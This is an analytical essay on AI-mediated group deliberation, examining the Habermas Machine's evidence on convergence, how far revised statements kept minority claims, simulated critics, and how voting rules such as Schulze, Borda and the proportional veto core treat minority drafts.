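People's positions moved closer together over the full session. Before and after it, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the share of the group on one side minus the share on the other. In a group of five in which everyone takes a side, a three-to-two split scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so this is roughly one net switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort,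 the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups did not converge. It would be easy to credit the critique round with the difference, but the conditions differed in more than one way:

| What participants read | Critique round | Change in group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statements (three cohorts) | Yes | +8.6, +9.3 and +5.9 points |
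| A human mediator's statement that beat the machine's | No | A similar rise, in an exploratory analysis |
| Each other's opinions | No | −0.5 points, within chance |

The second row suggests that groups can converge without criticising anything. Reading a good joint statement may be enough. The critique round may add to the effect, but measuring how much would require a condition in which participants read the machine's statements without responding to them.

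The initial majority grew more often than the initial minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also ended up closer to the others' initial positions. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that a good statement helps people change their views. The reverse is also possible, since someone who has already moved toward the group's view will probably like the group's statement more.

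However, in the surveys at the end of each discussion, participants reported no change of view 60.3% of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30.1% of the time. When they chose the text that best expressed their current view, 66.6% picked the final group statement and 33.3% their own original opinion. So in at least 27% of cases, participants must have reported no change of view but still picked the group's statement over their own. Persuasion doesn't explain those choices well, unless the participants had changed their views without noticing. Some may simply have found the model's prose clearer than their own.

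Both things probably happened, to different people. The experiments can't show which critics belong to which group, because participants rated their positions only before the first question and after the last. If they had also rated them after reading the first winning statement and again after reading the revision, the ratings would show when any shift happened. Organisers could also ask each critic whether the new text deals with their objection. Finding out whether the revised statements actually contain the minority's content requires analysing the text.

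The main results held in a more representative group. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. They also preferred the revised statements, and agreement within groups rose. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

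The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include, so its participants shifted by ten points or more on some national issues after reading little except text that a model had written from their neighbours' opinions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the model's leaning could explain these shifts and found no significant link between the side a statement favoured and the side the group moved toward. The results from the cohorts and the assembly support one another, but one team ran them all with the same system, in one country, within eight months.

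### Simulated critics

Writing critiques takes time, so researchers have tried using models to write them. Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on data from 1,332 Habermas Machine discussions and evaluated them on another 330. Each model received the question, the draft, a participant's opinion and what that participant had written about other questions, and had to produce the participant's critique. A participant's other opinions and critiques helped much more than demographic details such as age, education and party.

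The wealth-tax example shows how a simulated critic can fail. The real participant accepted the tax but feared that rich people would leave. The smaller trained model's critique omitted this objection and praised the draft for capturing "the nuances of the issue well". The larger model without this training produced a critique questioning whether the tax should exist at all, which the participant had not done. The larger trained model's critique was close to what the participant wrote, supporting the draft but adding that the tax should not be so severe that people leave the country.

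The researchers then gave the simulated critiques to the Habermas Machine in place of the real ones and had another language model compare the resulting revisions. The revision's win rate was 13% below the ceiling when they replaced one randomly chosen critique with the weakest model's output, and 30% below when they replaced all of them. They attribute the small effect of a single critique to the mediating model, which they observed "disregards outlier critiques".

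The two figures don't establish this, though it would be bad for a lone dissenter, whose objection is likely to be an outlier. Groups had three to five members, so one critique was a fifth to a third of the total, yet replacing it lowered the win rate by more than two fifths as much as replacing them all. Effects on win rate need not add up across critiques, but the comparison gives little reason to think the system ignored the outlier. When an untrained model wrote one participant's critique, that participant's predicted agreement with the revision also fell significantly, so the content of a single critique did affect how well the text suited that participant. The outliers in this test were mostly poor imitations, and a mediator might treat a sincere and well-argued objection differently.

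No participant judged whether the simulated critiques represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and intend the models for testing procedures, not for replacing people in real decisions.

### Delegated objections

*Habermolt*, the public platform for AI agents, delegates more than the critiques to the agents. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions on its own. It writes the user's opinion, ranks the candidate statements, and can add a candidate if it thinks an important position is missing. There is no separate critique stage. Users who disagree can edit what their agent wrote, and the platform then recounts the rankings.

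Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes alone began with the same four words. This similarity makes it less likely that revisions are rare because the agents represent their users well. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and similar users may have similar views. Still, the developers suspect that the model's own slant on a topic replaces the agent's information about its user.

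Editing an opinion also gives the system less information than a critique does. A critic in the Habermas Machine responds to a particular draft and can point out the sentence that is wrong. A Habermolt user who changes their opinion from "charge cars" to "buses first" gives no reason, and the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented them or they have since changed their mind. Corrections do not carry over to earlier discussions in which the agent made the same mistake.

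The developers also compared ten ways of producing a single statement, using ten discussions and two language models as judges. The platform's method scored highest for representing the agents, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on the text. A single prompt that asked for a specific statement scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well this more specific text represented the agents. One judged it better than an ordinary single-prompt statement in only 26% of clear comparisons, and the other in 87%. The developers suggest rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific. This revision would not involve critics, and the participants would need to vote again to show that they still accept the result.

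### Do simulated groups agree too easily?

Simulated participants would make it cheap to test many versions of a critique round, provided that they disagree about as often as people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they do, using records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao created one AI agent for each person, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk.

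About a fifth of the humans never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke. To make the comparison fairer, Shao looked at the 45 groups in which every human had taken part. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of the human groups, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups when the model ran in chat mode and 95.6% when it ran in reasoning mode. The gaps hardly changed in a second comparison, which used the answers people had actually submitted in 98 groups.

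Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so the agents could not rely on the familiar solution. In the reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Unlike a logic puzzle, a dispute about a congestion charge may have no correct answer. Shao also ran a small exploratory test on a classroom discussion of whether it is ethical to use AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. In that test the error went the other way, and the agents stuck to their initial opinions more than the students did. Neither test matches the Habermas Machine's procedure, because its participants don't talk to each other. A designer who tries out a critique round on simulated people cannot assume that it will overstate or understate agreement until someone has compared the simulation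 with a human group on the same kind of question.

### More than one round

Participants could criticise the revised statement too, and the system could rewrite it again. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a possible extension in their 2026 assessment, but their experiments stopped after one round of critiques. A second round might let the four opponents of an immediate charge notice that "better buses" does not mean "buses first", but it might also wear them down.

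In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write medical second opinions, simulated reviewers in different clinical roles read each report, and the model revises it until all of them accept it or the process ends. All reviewers accepted 39.6% of the 3,040 reports at the first review, 84.7% by the end of the second round and 97.8% by the end of the process. With one model, Qwen3.5-27B, every reviewer dissented at first, but almost every case ended in consensus.

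These reviewers were models judging medical reports, and political groups may behave differently. If political groups behaved the same way, a second round would be worth the time and later rounds would add little. The acceptance figures alone do not show whether the reports improved or the reviewers gave in. After the reviewers had unanimously accepted a report, a separate step wrote the answer that the user received. A deliberation system with such a step could drop a dissenter's condition from a statement that everyone had already approved.

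## Did the revised statements keep what the minority said?

The main evidence that the revised statements kept what the minority said comes from the team that built the Habermas Machine. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that successful statements "incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority position". They base this on measuring where each text lies between agreement and disagreement.

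### Measuring the minority's weight

The measurement uses text embeddings. For each question, Tessler and colleagues embedded two opposite answers, for example one in favour of raising taxes and one against. The line between these two points in a 768-dimensional space serves as a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then embedded every opinion and group statement and projected it onto the line, which gave each text a single position score. The score excludes everything else in the embedding, which they call the residual.

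To check the scale, they compared the scores of participants' written opinions with the participants' own ratings from before the discussion. The correlation was 0.64, so the two measures share about 41% of their variation (0.64²). This is good evidence that the scale captures stance in opinions, which usually take a side, but weaker evidence that it does so in group statements, which often weigh both sides.

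The position scores of 96% of the group statements fell between the lowest and highest scores of the group's opinions, which the researchers take as a sign of compromise. The figure is well above chance, since a sixth opinion drawn from the same pool as the other five would fall inside their range about two thirds of the time. But a divided group has a wide range, and any text near the middle falls inside it.

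The last step estimates how much each side contributed. The researchers split each group by whether its members had agreed or disagreed with the position beforehand, and called the smaller side the minority. They modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The minority weight is the sum of the minority members' weights.

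Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The second figure has a standard error of 0.03, so the true average is probably between 0.30 and 0.42. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. In their 2026 assessment, they again describe the revised statements as giving the minority more than its share.

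Chooi and colleagues object that the result holds only on average. Two groups whose minorities have weights of 0 and 0.58 also average 0.29.

### Different texts with the same weight

A more basic problem is that the weight depends only on a statement's position. Suppose majority opinions score +1 and minority opinions score −1. With a minority weight of w, the statement's score is (1 − w) × 1 + w × (−1), or 1 − 2w. A statement that scores 0 therefore gets a minority weight of 0.5, whatever its content.

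The congestion-charge case shows what this can hide. The scores below are assumptions chosen to place each text at a plausible point on the line.

| Statement | Score | Minority weight | What it takes from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (charge every car) | +1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Charge some cars at busy times | +0.28 | 0.36 | Nothing |
| Charge every car and spend the money on outer bus lines | +0.28 | 0.36 | The concern about buses, but not the wait |
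| V (balance both aims) | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Charge every car from the day the new bus lines open | 0 | 0.5 | The demand for buses first |
| D (buses first) | −1 | 1 | Everything |

The four opponents are 40% of the group, so by this measure V gives them more than their share even though it doesn't mention buses. On the same scale, the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 is a move from +0.42 to +0.28, or 7% of the distance between the two sides. That move could come from adding something the minority asked for or removing something the majority asked for.

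The problem arises partly because the weights must add up to 1, so every position is attributed to somebody's opinion. The effect is stronger when the minority's opinion is mild. If the majority is at +1 and the minority is at −0.2, a neutral statement at 0 gets a minority weight of 0.83.

Tessler and colleagues' method has no safeguard against this, because V would differ from a real compromise mostly in the residual, which the score leaves out. They note that other embedding models and other definitions of the line are possible, but any single line from "no" to "yes" would have the same limitation. *Habermas Machine*, a forum post explaining the system, calls the analysis "pretty ad hoc" but accepts that some demonstration of neutrality would matter in high-stakes use.

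The exact match between 29% and 0.29 is also less impressive than it looks, because random error in the scores pushes the estimate towards that result. If the five members' scores were pure noise, the best-fitting average would give each member a weight of 0.2, since equal weights cancel noise best. A lone dissenter would then get 0.2 and a minority of two would get 0.4, matching their shares of the group. This effect is only partial here because the real scores contain a good deal of information. It also can't explain the 0.36, because noise would pull that figure down towards 0.29. The revised statements probably did move towards the minority's side, perhaps by more than the estimate shows, but it is uncertain how this happened.

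### Preferences and outside raters

The best defense of the system is that people would have noticed if the revisions said less. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, and outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. Dong and colleagues, who also used Habermas Machine data, found that fewer participants strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements, which supports the same defense.

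These results make it unlikely that the revisions generally lacked substance. They are weaker evidence that the revisions kept what the minority said, because a statement can be informative by setting out the majority's reasons in detail, and the majority casts most of the votes behind the preference figures.

Another limitation is that the raters scored only first drafts, so their scores cannot show whether the revisions stayed informative as they moved towards the minority's views.

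The same raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view. This is the study's most direct judgment on the question, and it doesn't support the idea that the machine is especially good at including minorities. It also doesn't prove that the two were equal, and even if they were, the human mediators were amateurs, so both might have included little of what the minority said. A better test would show raters a dissenter's opinion and critique, then the initial and revised winning statements in random order, and ask which contains more of what the dissenter asked for.

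### Which side grew

After the critiques, the statements moved towards the minority, but participants' own positions more often moved towards the majority. Of the 1,047 discussions in the three main cohorts, 803 began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the initial minority in 20% to 26%.

The gap understates the pull of the majority, which has fewer people left to win over. In a group split four to one, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority. If each person had a 10% chance of switching sides at random, the minority would grow about 31% of the time and the majority about 7%. In practice, majorities grew more often than minorities.

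Growth in the majority does not show that the minority's content disappeared. A dissenter may join the majority because they gave in, or because the statement met their condition and so includes something from the minority. Growth in the minority is equally hard to interpret, since an argument in an earlier draft can persuade people even if it never reached the final text.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether people had changed their views because they saw many statements that leaned towards the majority. They found no significant relationship between the two (P = 0.37) and concluded that the contents of the statements changed people's views, not mere exposure to the majority's view. If they are right, the position score does not capture the contents that mattered. A noisy score could also have hidden a real relationship.

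### Asking people, asking models and scoring specificity

One alternative is to ask participants how well a text captures their own view, as the abortion pilot did. An opponent of the congestion charge could then give V a low score, wherever it falls on a line. But a low score would not show which claim was missing, and someone who cared about the conclusion might give a high score without noticing that their reason was gone.

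Language models can give such ratings cheaply, but not very accurately. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that general-purpose models' ratings of representativeness correlated with people's ratings at about 0.35 at most. The researchers' own trained evaluator did better overall. When it ranked five summarising models, its order matched the human order perfectly for informativeness, but the rank correlation for representativeness was only 0.60. The evaluator therefore did worst on the quality that matters most to a minority, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

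*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) instead compares consensus proposals with participants' initial opinions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. ChatGPT 4.0's first proposals scored close to 0.75. This measure uses the whole embedding rather than one line through it, but it doesn't separate topic from substance. "Buses before the charge" and "the charge before buses" would probably score as very similar because they share nearly all their words, even though they set opposite priorities.

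Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, scored a statement's commitments separately from its support. They asked 44 US university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. After each draft, a language model predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support it, and the students could revise the text to win more support. One group could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the other saw only the distribution of predicted support.

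The researchers' rubric gives a statement up to three points for specificity:

| Points | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone could agree | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | A direction | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one concrete number or condition | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | Several concrete details, often linked | A rise to $18, paid for by a tax on the top 1%, with stipends for small businesses |

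It scores reasons separately and gives one more point for acknowledging competing concerns.

Both groups ended with similar predicted support, about 70% to 75%. But the students who could hear the reasons acknowledged other concerns more often, averaging 0.59 points against 0.31 for those who saw only the support figures. The groups' specificity scores were 1.68 and 1.57 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. One student who had seen only the support figures described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself".

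Humans wrote these drafts and the support was predicted, so the result does not show how the Habermas Machine's statements would score. The scores also came from a model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed closely with two human coders, but only on the 12 statements that the coders had used to refine the rubric.

The overall score can also mislead because it gives equal weight to specificity, reasons and acknowledgment. V might earn the acknowledgment point for naming two competing aims, which would give it 1/3 overall. M, with only two points for specificity, would score 2/9. The vague statement would therefore score higher, and readers would see that M was more specific only if researchers reported each quality separately. Even then, a high specificity score would not show whose demands the statement contains, since a detailed plan written entirely by the majority could get all three specificity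 points.

Counting the views in a text can reveal losses that a measure of stance misses. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote a text that presented three perspectives. After 100 rewrites, an average of only 0.91 perspectives remained, and most of the loss came in the first 20. Yet the advocacy score, assigned by another model, rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, which is still near the balanced end of the scale. The Habermas Machine rewrites a statement only once, and with new input from participants, so its losses could be much smaller.

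### Following each claim

The most direct test would follow each of the minority's claims from the original opinion to the final statement. Coders would list the claims in the opinions and critiques of everyone on the smaller side, then look for each one in the drafts, the finalists, the first winner, the revised drafts and the revised winner. Four labels would cover most cases, shown here for the claim that there should be no charge before the new bus lines run:

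| Label | Meaning | Example in a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The group adopts the claim | "The charge will start once the new bus lines are running." |
| Softened | The group adopts something weaker | "The city should improve buses as it introduces the charge." |
| Merely attributed | The text reports the claim without adopting it | "Some residents would prefer to wait for better buses." |
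| Dropped | The claim does not appear | "The city should balance mobility and clean air." |

The third label matters because a sentence beginning with "some residents" can make a text look inclusive without changing what the group proposes. Such a sentence still has some value because readers learn that the objection exists. The coders should also separate conclusions from reasons. In the speed-limit example from Bakker and colleagues, the model dropped one person's demand for lower limits but kept the concern about fuel use as a subject for public education. If the coders counted both as one claim, they would have to label it softened, which would hide the loss of the demand.

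Coders would need to trace the majority's claims in the same way. Any short statement leaves things out, so a minority that loses half its claims is treated worse only if the majority loses a smaller share. Claims from other groups that discussed the same question separately would provide a second baseline, because a common argument may appear in a group's statement even if nobody in that group made it. The coders should not know which side made a claim or whether a statement came before or after the critiques.

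Tracing every stage would also show where a claim disappeared. If none of the 64 initial drafts included the bus condition, the writing model left it out. If several drafts included it but none of the four finalists did, the simulated election eliminated it. If a finalist included it but the participants ranked another text higher, their vote eliminated it. The position scores that Tessler and colleagues report cannot distinguish these cases.

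The session on compulsory voting offers a small example. *Habermas Machine* summarises the texts instead of quoting them in full, so the labels are provisional:

| Claim | First winner | Revised winner |
|---|---|---|
| Voting should be compulsory (the dissenter's conclusion) | Dropped, as the text mostly argues against it | Dropped |
| Compulsory voting may have benefits (a reason on the dissenter's side) | Softened or merely attributed | Little changed |
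| The government should raise turnout without coercion (nobody's original claim) | Added by the model | Little changed |

The critique round did not restore any of the dissenter's opinion to the statement, but the dissenter had stopped taking part by then. One session is weak evidence, and the winning revised statement came from a version of the system without the simulated election.

The example shows how a minority could get its proportional weight and still lose its main claim. In a group split four to one, a weight of 0.2 puts the statement at +0.6. A text could plausibly score +0.6 by arguing for the majority's conclusion while conceding that the minority has a point.

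No published study seems to follow minority claims through a deliberation system in this way. The closest, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is about academic writing. It had models criticise and revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers, then used software to label each claim in the originals as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped.

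After one round of critique and revision, three recent GPT models retracted 11% to 25% of the claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. Two of the GPT models and Claude retracted fewer than 1% when they only polished the text. In one paragraph, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", but the revision stated that they did not claim this.

This matters for the minority weight because it shows that a model can respond to criticism by withdrawing the criticised claim, without adding anything the critic wanted. If the four opponents attack the plan to charge every car and the model replaces it with "consider some form of charge", the statement moves towards them and their measured weight rises, even though the bus lines are still missing. The models in this study wrote their own critiques and worked on scientific claims, so the retraction rates do not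 carry over to the Habermas Machine. Retracting a claim can also be the right response, and Liao and colleagues found that many of the retractions they checked corrected overstated claims. In a deliberation, dropping a demand that half the group rejects may be a fair concession, but it does not add the minority's own demand to the statement.

The study also shows the risk of leaving the labels to software. Two PhD students checked 58 claims, 46 of which the software had marked as retracted, and agreed on a retraction in only 18 cases. Models may also be poor judges of whether a text still makes definite enough claims. Two AI reviewers gave paragraphs lower scores after another model removed only the unsupported qualifications, although people who checked a sample of such qualifications found most of them redundant. Four human readers found heavily qualified versions harder to read than versions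 that a model had only polished.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) checks, case by case, whether groups of medical AI agents suppress a correct minority view. It leaves out one system, ReConcile, because that system only counts votes and writes no synthesis that could keep or drop a minority's reasoning. A political dispute may have no correct answer, but coders can still check whether a statement includes the minority's claim.

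The data for such a study already exist. Google DeepMind has published the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments. Hafid and colleagues have reused the records of the virtual citizens' assembly to compare ways of selecting participants' opinions. The public version lacks participants' political leanings, but coders would not need them to trace claims. Coders could identify the minority on each question from the positions people took before the discussion.

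## What happens to minority drafts when the votes are counted?

Suppose seeding has worked in the congestion-charge case, and D (buses first) is on the candidate slate with M (charge every car) and V (balance both aims). If people rank the drafts in line with their ratings, the six supporters of the charge put M first, V second and D last, and the four opponents put them in the reverse order.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares the drafts two at a time. M beats both V and D by six to four, so M wins. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) shows that the method always elects a draft that beats every rival. If the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method follows chains of victories from one draft to another and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The winner is a draft whose strongest chain to each rival is at least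 as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Two united camps of unequal size never produce a circle, so the larger camp's favourite wins, however small that camp's lead.

V has a higher mean rating than M, 5.0 against 4.0, but a ranking records only the order. The six rate M one level above V, and the four rate V four levels above M, but each person's ranking counts as one preference. Tessler and colleagues defend this loss of information in their 2026 assessment of the Habermas Machine, arguing that adding up ratings assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating.

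The Borda count, another ranked rule, gives points for each position. With three drafts, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. M gets 12 points, V 10 and D 8, so M wins again.

### A defeat before the vote

In the Habermas Machine, D can lose in the simulated elections before anyone reads it. Suppose each of the four batches of drafts contains versions of M, D and V, and the predictions are perfect. A version of M wins each batch, so the participants choose among four versions of M. The opponents see nothing like D on the ballot and may conclude that the model never wrote it.

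Better predictions would not help the minority, because the predicted votes are already right. An error could even help them, since D would win the batch six to four if the reward model misclassified two of the six supporters as opponents.

Tessler and colleagues accept that people may feel unrepresented by the candidates even when the ranking and counting are fair. Their original system did nothing to vary the pool beyond excluding exact repeats. They would like the drafts to reflect the spread of opinion in the group, and they suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so that participants can correct mistakes. A more varied pool would get D into the batches, but D would still not advance from them under the Schulze method. Organisers could reserve one of the four final places for the draft that the model predicts the outvoted participants would like best. D would still lose the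 final ballot, but all ten people would have read it before writing their critiques.

### Near-identical drafts

The main argument for the Schulze method is that language models tend to write several versions of the same draft, which split their supporters under plurality voting, where each person chooses one draft. If the slate has three versions of M and one of D, M's six supporters may give each version two votes, and D wins with four. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which has simulated jurors vote on a model's possible responses, treats this as a particular problem for model-written text because the responses come in clusters.

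A clone-proof rule avoids the problem. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines two candidates as perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a clone-proof rule, removing one of the two should not change the outcome. The Schulze method and instant runoff both meet this condition. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes.

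The Borda count does not meet it. Suppose the model adds a second bland draft, V′, which everyone ranks just below V. With four drafts, the positions are worth three, two, one and zero points. V now gets 20 points, M 18, D 12 and V′ 10. The extra draft has made V the winner instead of M, although nobody has changed their mind. The Schulze method still elects M.

Chooi and colleagues argue that clone-proofness is the wrong aim for a system meant to find common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable. Suppose 51 of 100 participants slightly prefer the insult. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 neutral drafts as if they were one, so the insult wins 51 to 49. Chooi and colleagues argue that the rule should take into account how rarely the model wrote the insult, because that indicates how marginal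 it is.

The example is a fair criticism of the result, but clone-proofness is only part of the cause. A majority prefers the insult to a neutral draft, so the insult would also win a straight vote against a single neutral draft. Clone-proofness only stops the other 98 neutral drafts from changing that outcome.

The guarantee also requires perfect clones, which Delemazure notes are unlikely in practice, especially with many voters. If one participant in ten ranks M between V and V′, the two are no longer clones and the guarantee no longer holds. Chooi and colleagues cite an election in which it failed with near-clones under the Schulze method. This weakness should matter less in the congestion-charge case, where the same six people prefer M to anything like V, however they order the bland drafts.

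### A right to block

As a replacement, Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of participants the power to block drafts, and larger groups can block more. A group blocks a draft if there is a set of other drafts that all its members prefer, and if

share of drafts in that set > 1 − group's share of participants.

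The core consists of the drafts that no group can block. A group with 30% of the participants can therefore block a draft if its members all prefer more than 70% of the slate to it. With equal weight on M, V and D, the test gives these results:

| Draft | Who objects | Share of the slate they prefer | Share they need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | The four | 2/3 (V and D) | More than 0.6 | Blocked |
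| D | The six | 2/3 (M and V) | More than 0.4 | Blocked |
| V | The six | 1/3 (M) | More than 0.4 | Survives |
| V | The four | 1/3 (D) | More than 0.6 | Survives |

Only V is left. The four opponents have blocked the plan they reject, which they could not do under the Schulze method. But V still doesn't mention buses, because a veto can only remove statements.

More simply, a united group of x people out of n, facing m drafts, can strike out the largest whole number of drafts below xm/n. For the four opponents, xm/n is 1.2, so they can strike out one draft. The six supporters can also strike out one, since their figure is 1.8. If one opponent changed sides, the remaining three would have a figure of 0.9 and could strike out nothing, while the seven supporters could strike out both D and V, leaving only M. With three drafts, a minority therefore needs more than a third of the participants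 to have any veto.

Chooi and colleagues use a draft's critical ε to measure how far it falls short. The critical ε is the smallest amount that must be added to the test's threshold so that nobody can block the draft. For M it is 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.07. For D it is 2/3 − 0.4, or about 0.27, because the group that objects is larger. For V it is zero.

They also give a procedure for slates too large to analyse in full. The model writes many drafts, then participants drawn at random, one per round, each strike out the remaining draft they like least until only one is left. The number of drafts needed depends on the desired precision, not the number of participants. For a 95% chance of a critical ε of at most 0.1, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts.

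A pool needs only about 30 drafts for a 95% chance of containing such a statement, but identifying it takes far more. By the same calculation, one Habermas Machine batch of 16 has a 95% chance of containing a draft with a critical ε of about 0.19 or less. These are worst-case figures. But when the slate is short, the procedure's outcome depends heavily on chance. With M, V and D, there are only two strikes, and V survives if the strikes come from different camps, which happens 48% of the time. M survives 36% of the time and D 16%.

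### The slate as a source of power

The veto core depends on what else is on the slate. Suppose each of the four opponents submits a version of D, and the slate consists of these four drafts, one M and one V. With six drafts on the slate, the four opponents can strike out two and the other six voters can strike out three. The opponents remove M and V. If the other six voters agree on which version of D they dislike least, they remove the other three, and that version wins. If they can't agree, more than one version of D may survive, but M and V are still eliminated.

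Nobody's opinion has changed. Other slates of six produce other winners:

| Candidate slate | Schulze method | Plurality | Proportional veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, V, D | M | M | V |
| M, V, four versions of D | M | M | The D that the six dislike least |
| Four versions of M, V, D | A version of M | D, if no M gets four votes | Only versions of M |
| M, D, four versions of V | M | M | Only versions of V |

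Under a veto rule, whoever chooses the candidates on the slate therefore has power over the result. Under the Schulze method, the opponents gain nothing by submitting more versions of D. The Borda result again depends on which candidates are on the slate. If both camps rank the four versions of D in the same order, the best of them gets 38 points and M gets 30. On *Habermolt*, where agents can add their own candidates, the Schulze method at least removes the incentive to submit many versions of the same statement.

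Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One option is to use whatever a neutral model tends to write, but sampling one model repeatedly may produce little variety. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts and grouped them by meaning. On a typical prompt, almost all the answers fell into one group. Answers from a larger model in the same family were no more varied, but a version without instruction training gave varied answers. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, lowered quality by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale.

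The models tested were small and answered general questions, so the pattern may not hold for large models drafting policy. If it does, a single prompt could fill the slate with versions of V, and the right to strike out some of them would make little difference.

Another option is one draft per participant, which is close to what Chooi and colleagues do in their experiments. The congestion-charge slate would then have six versions of M and four of D. The six supporters could strike out five drafts and would remove all four versions of D. The four opponents could strike out three versions of M, so the surviving drafts would be majority drafts, but not the ones the opponents like least. If one supporter had written that the charge should pay for outer bus lines, the opponents could protect that version by striking out harsher ones. Some minority content might then survive inside a majority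 draft.

Adding a compromise is often more useful than adding copies of D. Suppose the slate has M, V, D and a compromise C, which would charge every car from the day the new bus lines open. The four prefer C to V. If the six do too, C is the only draft in the core. If the six prefer V, they can strike out both C and D, and V wins. Whether the bus condition survives therefore depends on whether the majority prefers a definite compromise to a vague sentence.

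Researchers have also tried to limit the slate's influence by weighting drafts by their support. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), each participant's k favourite drafts gain weight. If k equals the number of drafts, all drafts have equal weight and the result is the proportional veto core. If k is 1, M has a weight of 0.6, D 0.4 and V zero. The drafts that the four opponents prefer to M hold only 0.4 of the total weight, so the opponents can't block M, and it wins. Adding versions of D would not help them, since those versions would share the same four first choices. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes k as controlling the trade-off between majority power and minority protection. It also lists practical problems to which researchers have applied the proportional core, including siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

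The unmodified core can also elect a draft that nobody wants. Suppose ten people rank eleven drafts. Ten of the drafts each please nine people and are ranked last by the remaining person, who is different for each draft. Everyone ranks the eleventh draft second to last. Each person can block one draft alone, so all ten popular drafts are blocked and the eleventh wins. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure and proposes several repairs. One prevents people from helping to block a draft they approve of. Another makes people's blocking power depend on how much approval the draft has, and no draft passes without approval from at least half of the participants.

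The first repair would protect V if a rating of 4 or more counts as approval. The four opponents would then approve of V and could no longer strike it out, however many versions of D are on the slate. V and one version of D would both survive, and someone would still have to choose between them.

### Approval in every cluster

Bridging rules require a draft to have approval in every opinion cluster, and the clusters are fixed before the count. If the two camps are the clusters, V scores 1 under the Polis and Remesh formulas, and M and D score 0. The formulas score each draft separately, so extra versions of M or D don't change these scores. A version of V wins on every slate in the table above, which means bridging rules resist flooding but also make it pointless to seed D.

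A bridging rule can still select specific text if both sides accept it. If everyone rates C at 4 or higher, C and V both score 1, so the rule neither favours nor penalises the bus condition. Organisers could then break the tie in favour of the more specific draft.

The result also depends on how the software divides people into clusters. Suppose it forms two clusters of five, putting one supporter of the charge with the four opponents. M now has 100% approval in one cluster and 20% in the other, for a product of 0.2 under the Polis formula. D has 0% and 80%, for a product of zero. If V were not on the slate, M would win because one person was put in the wrong cluster.

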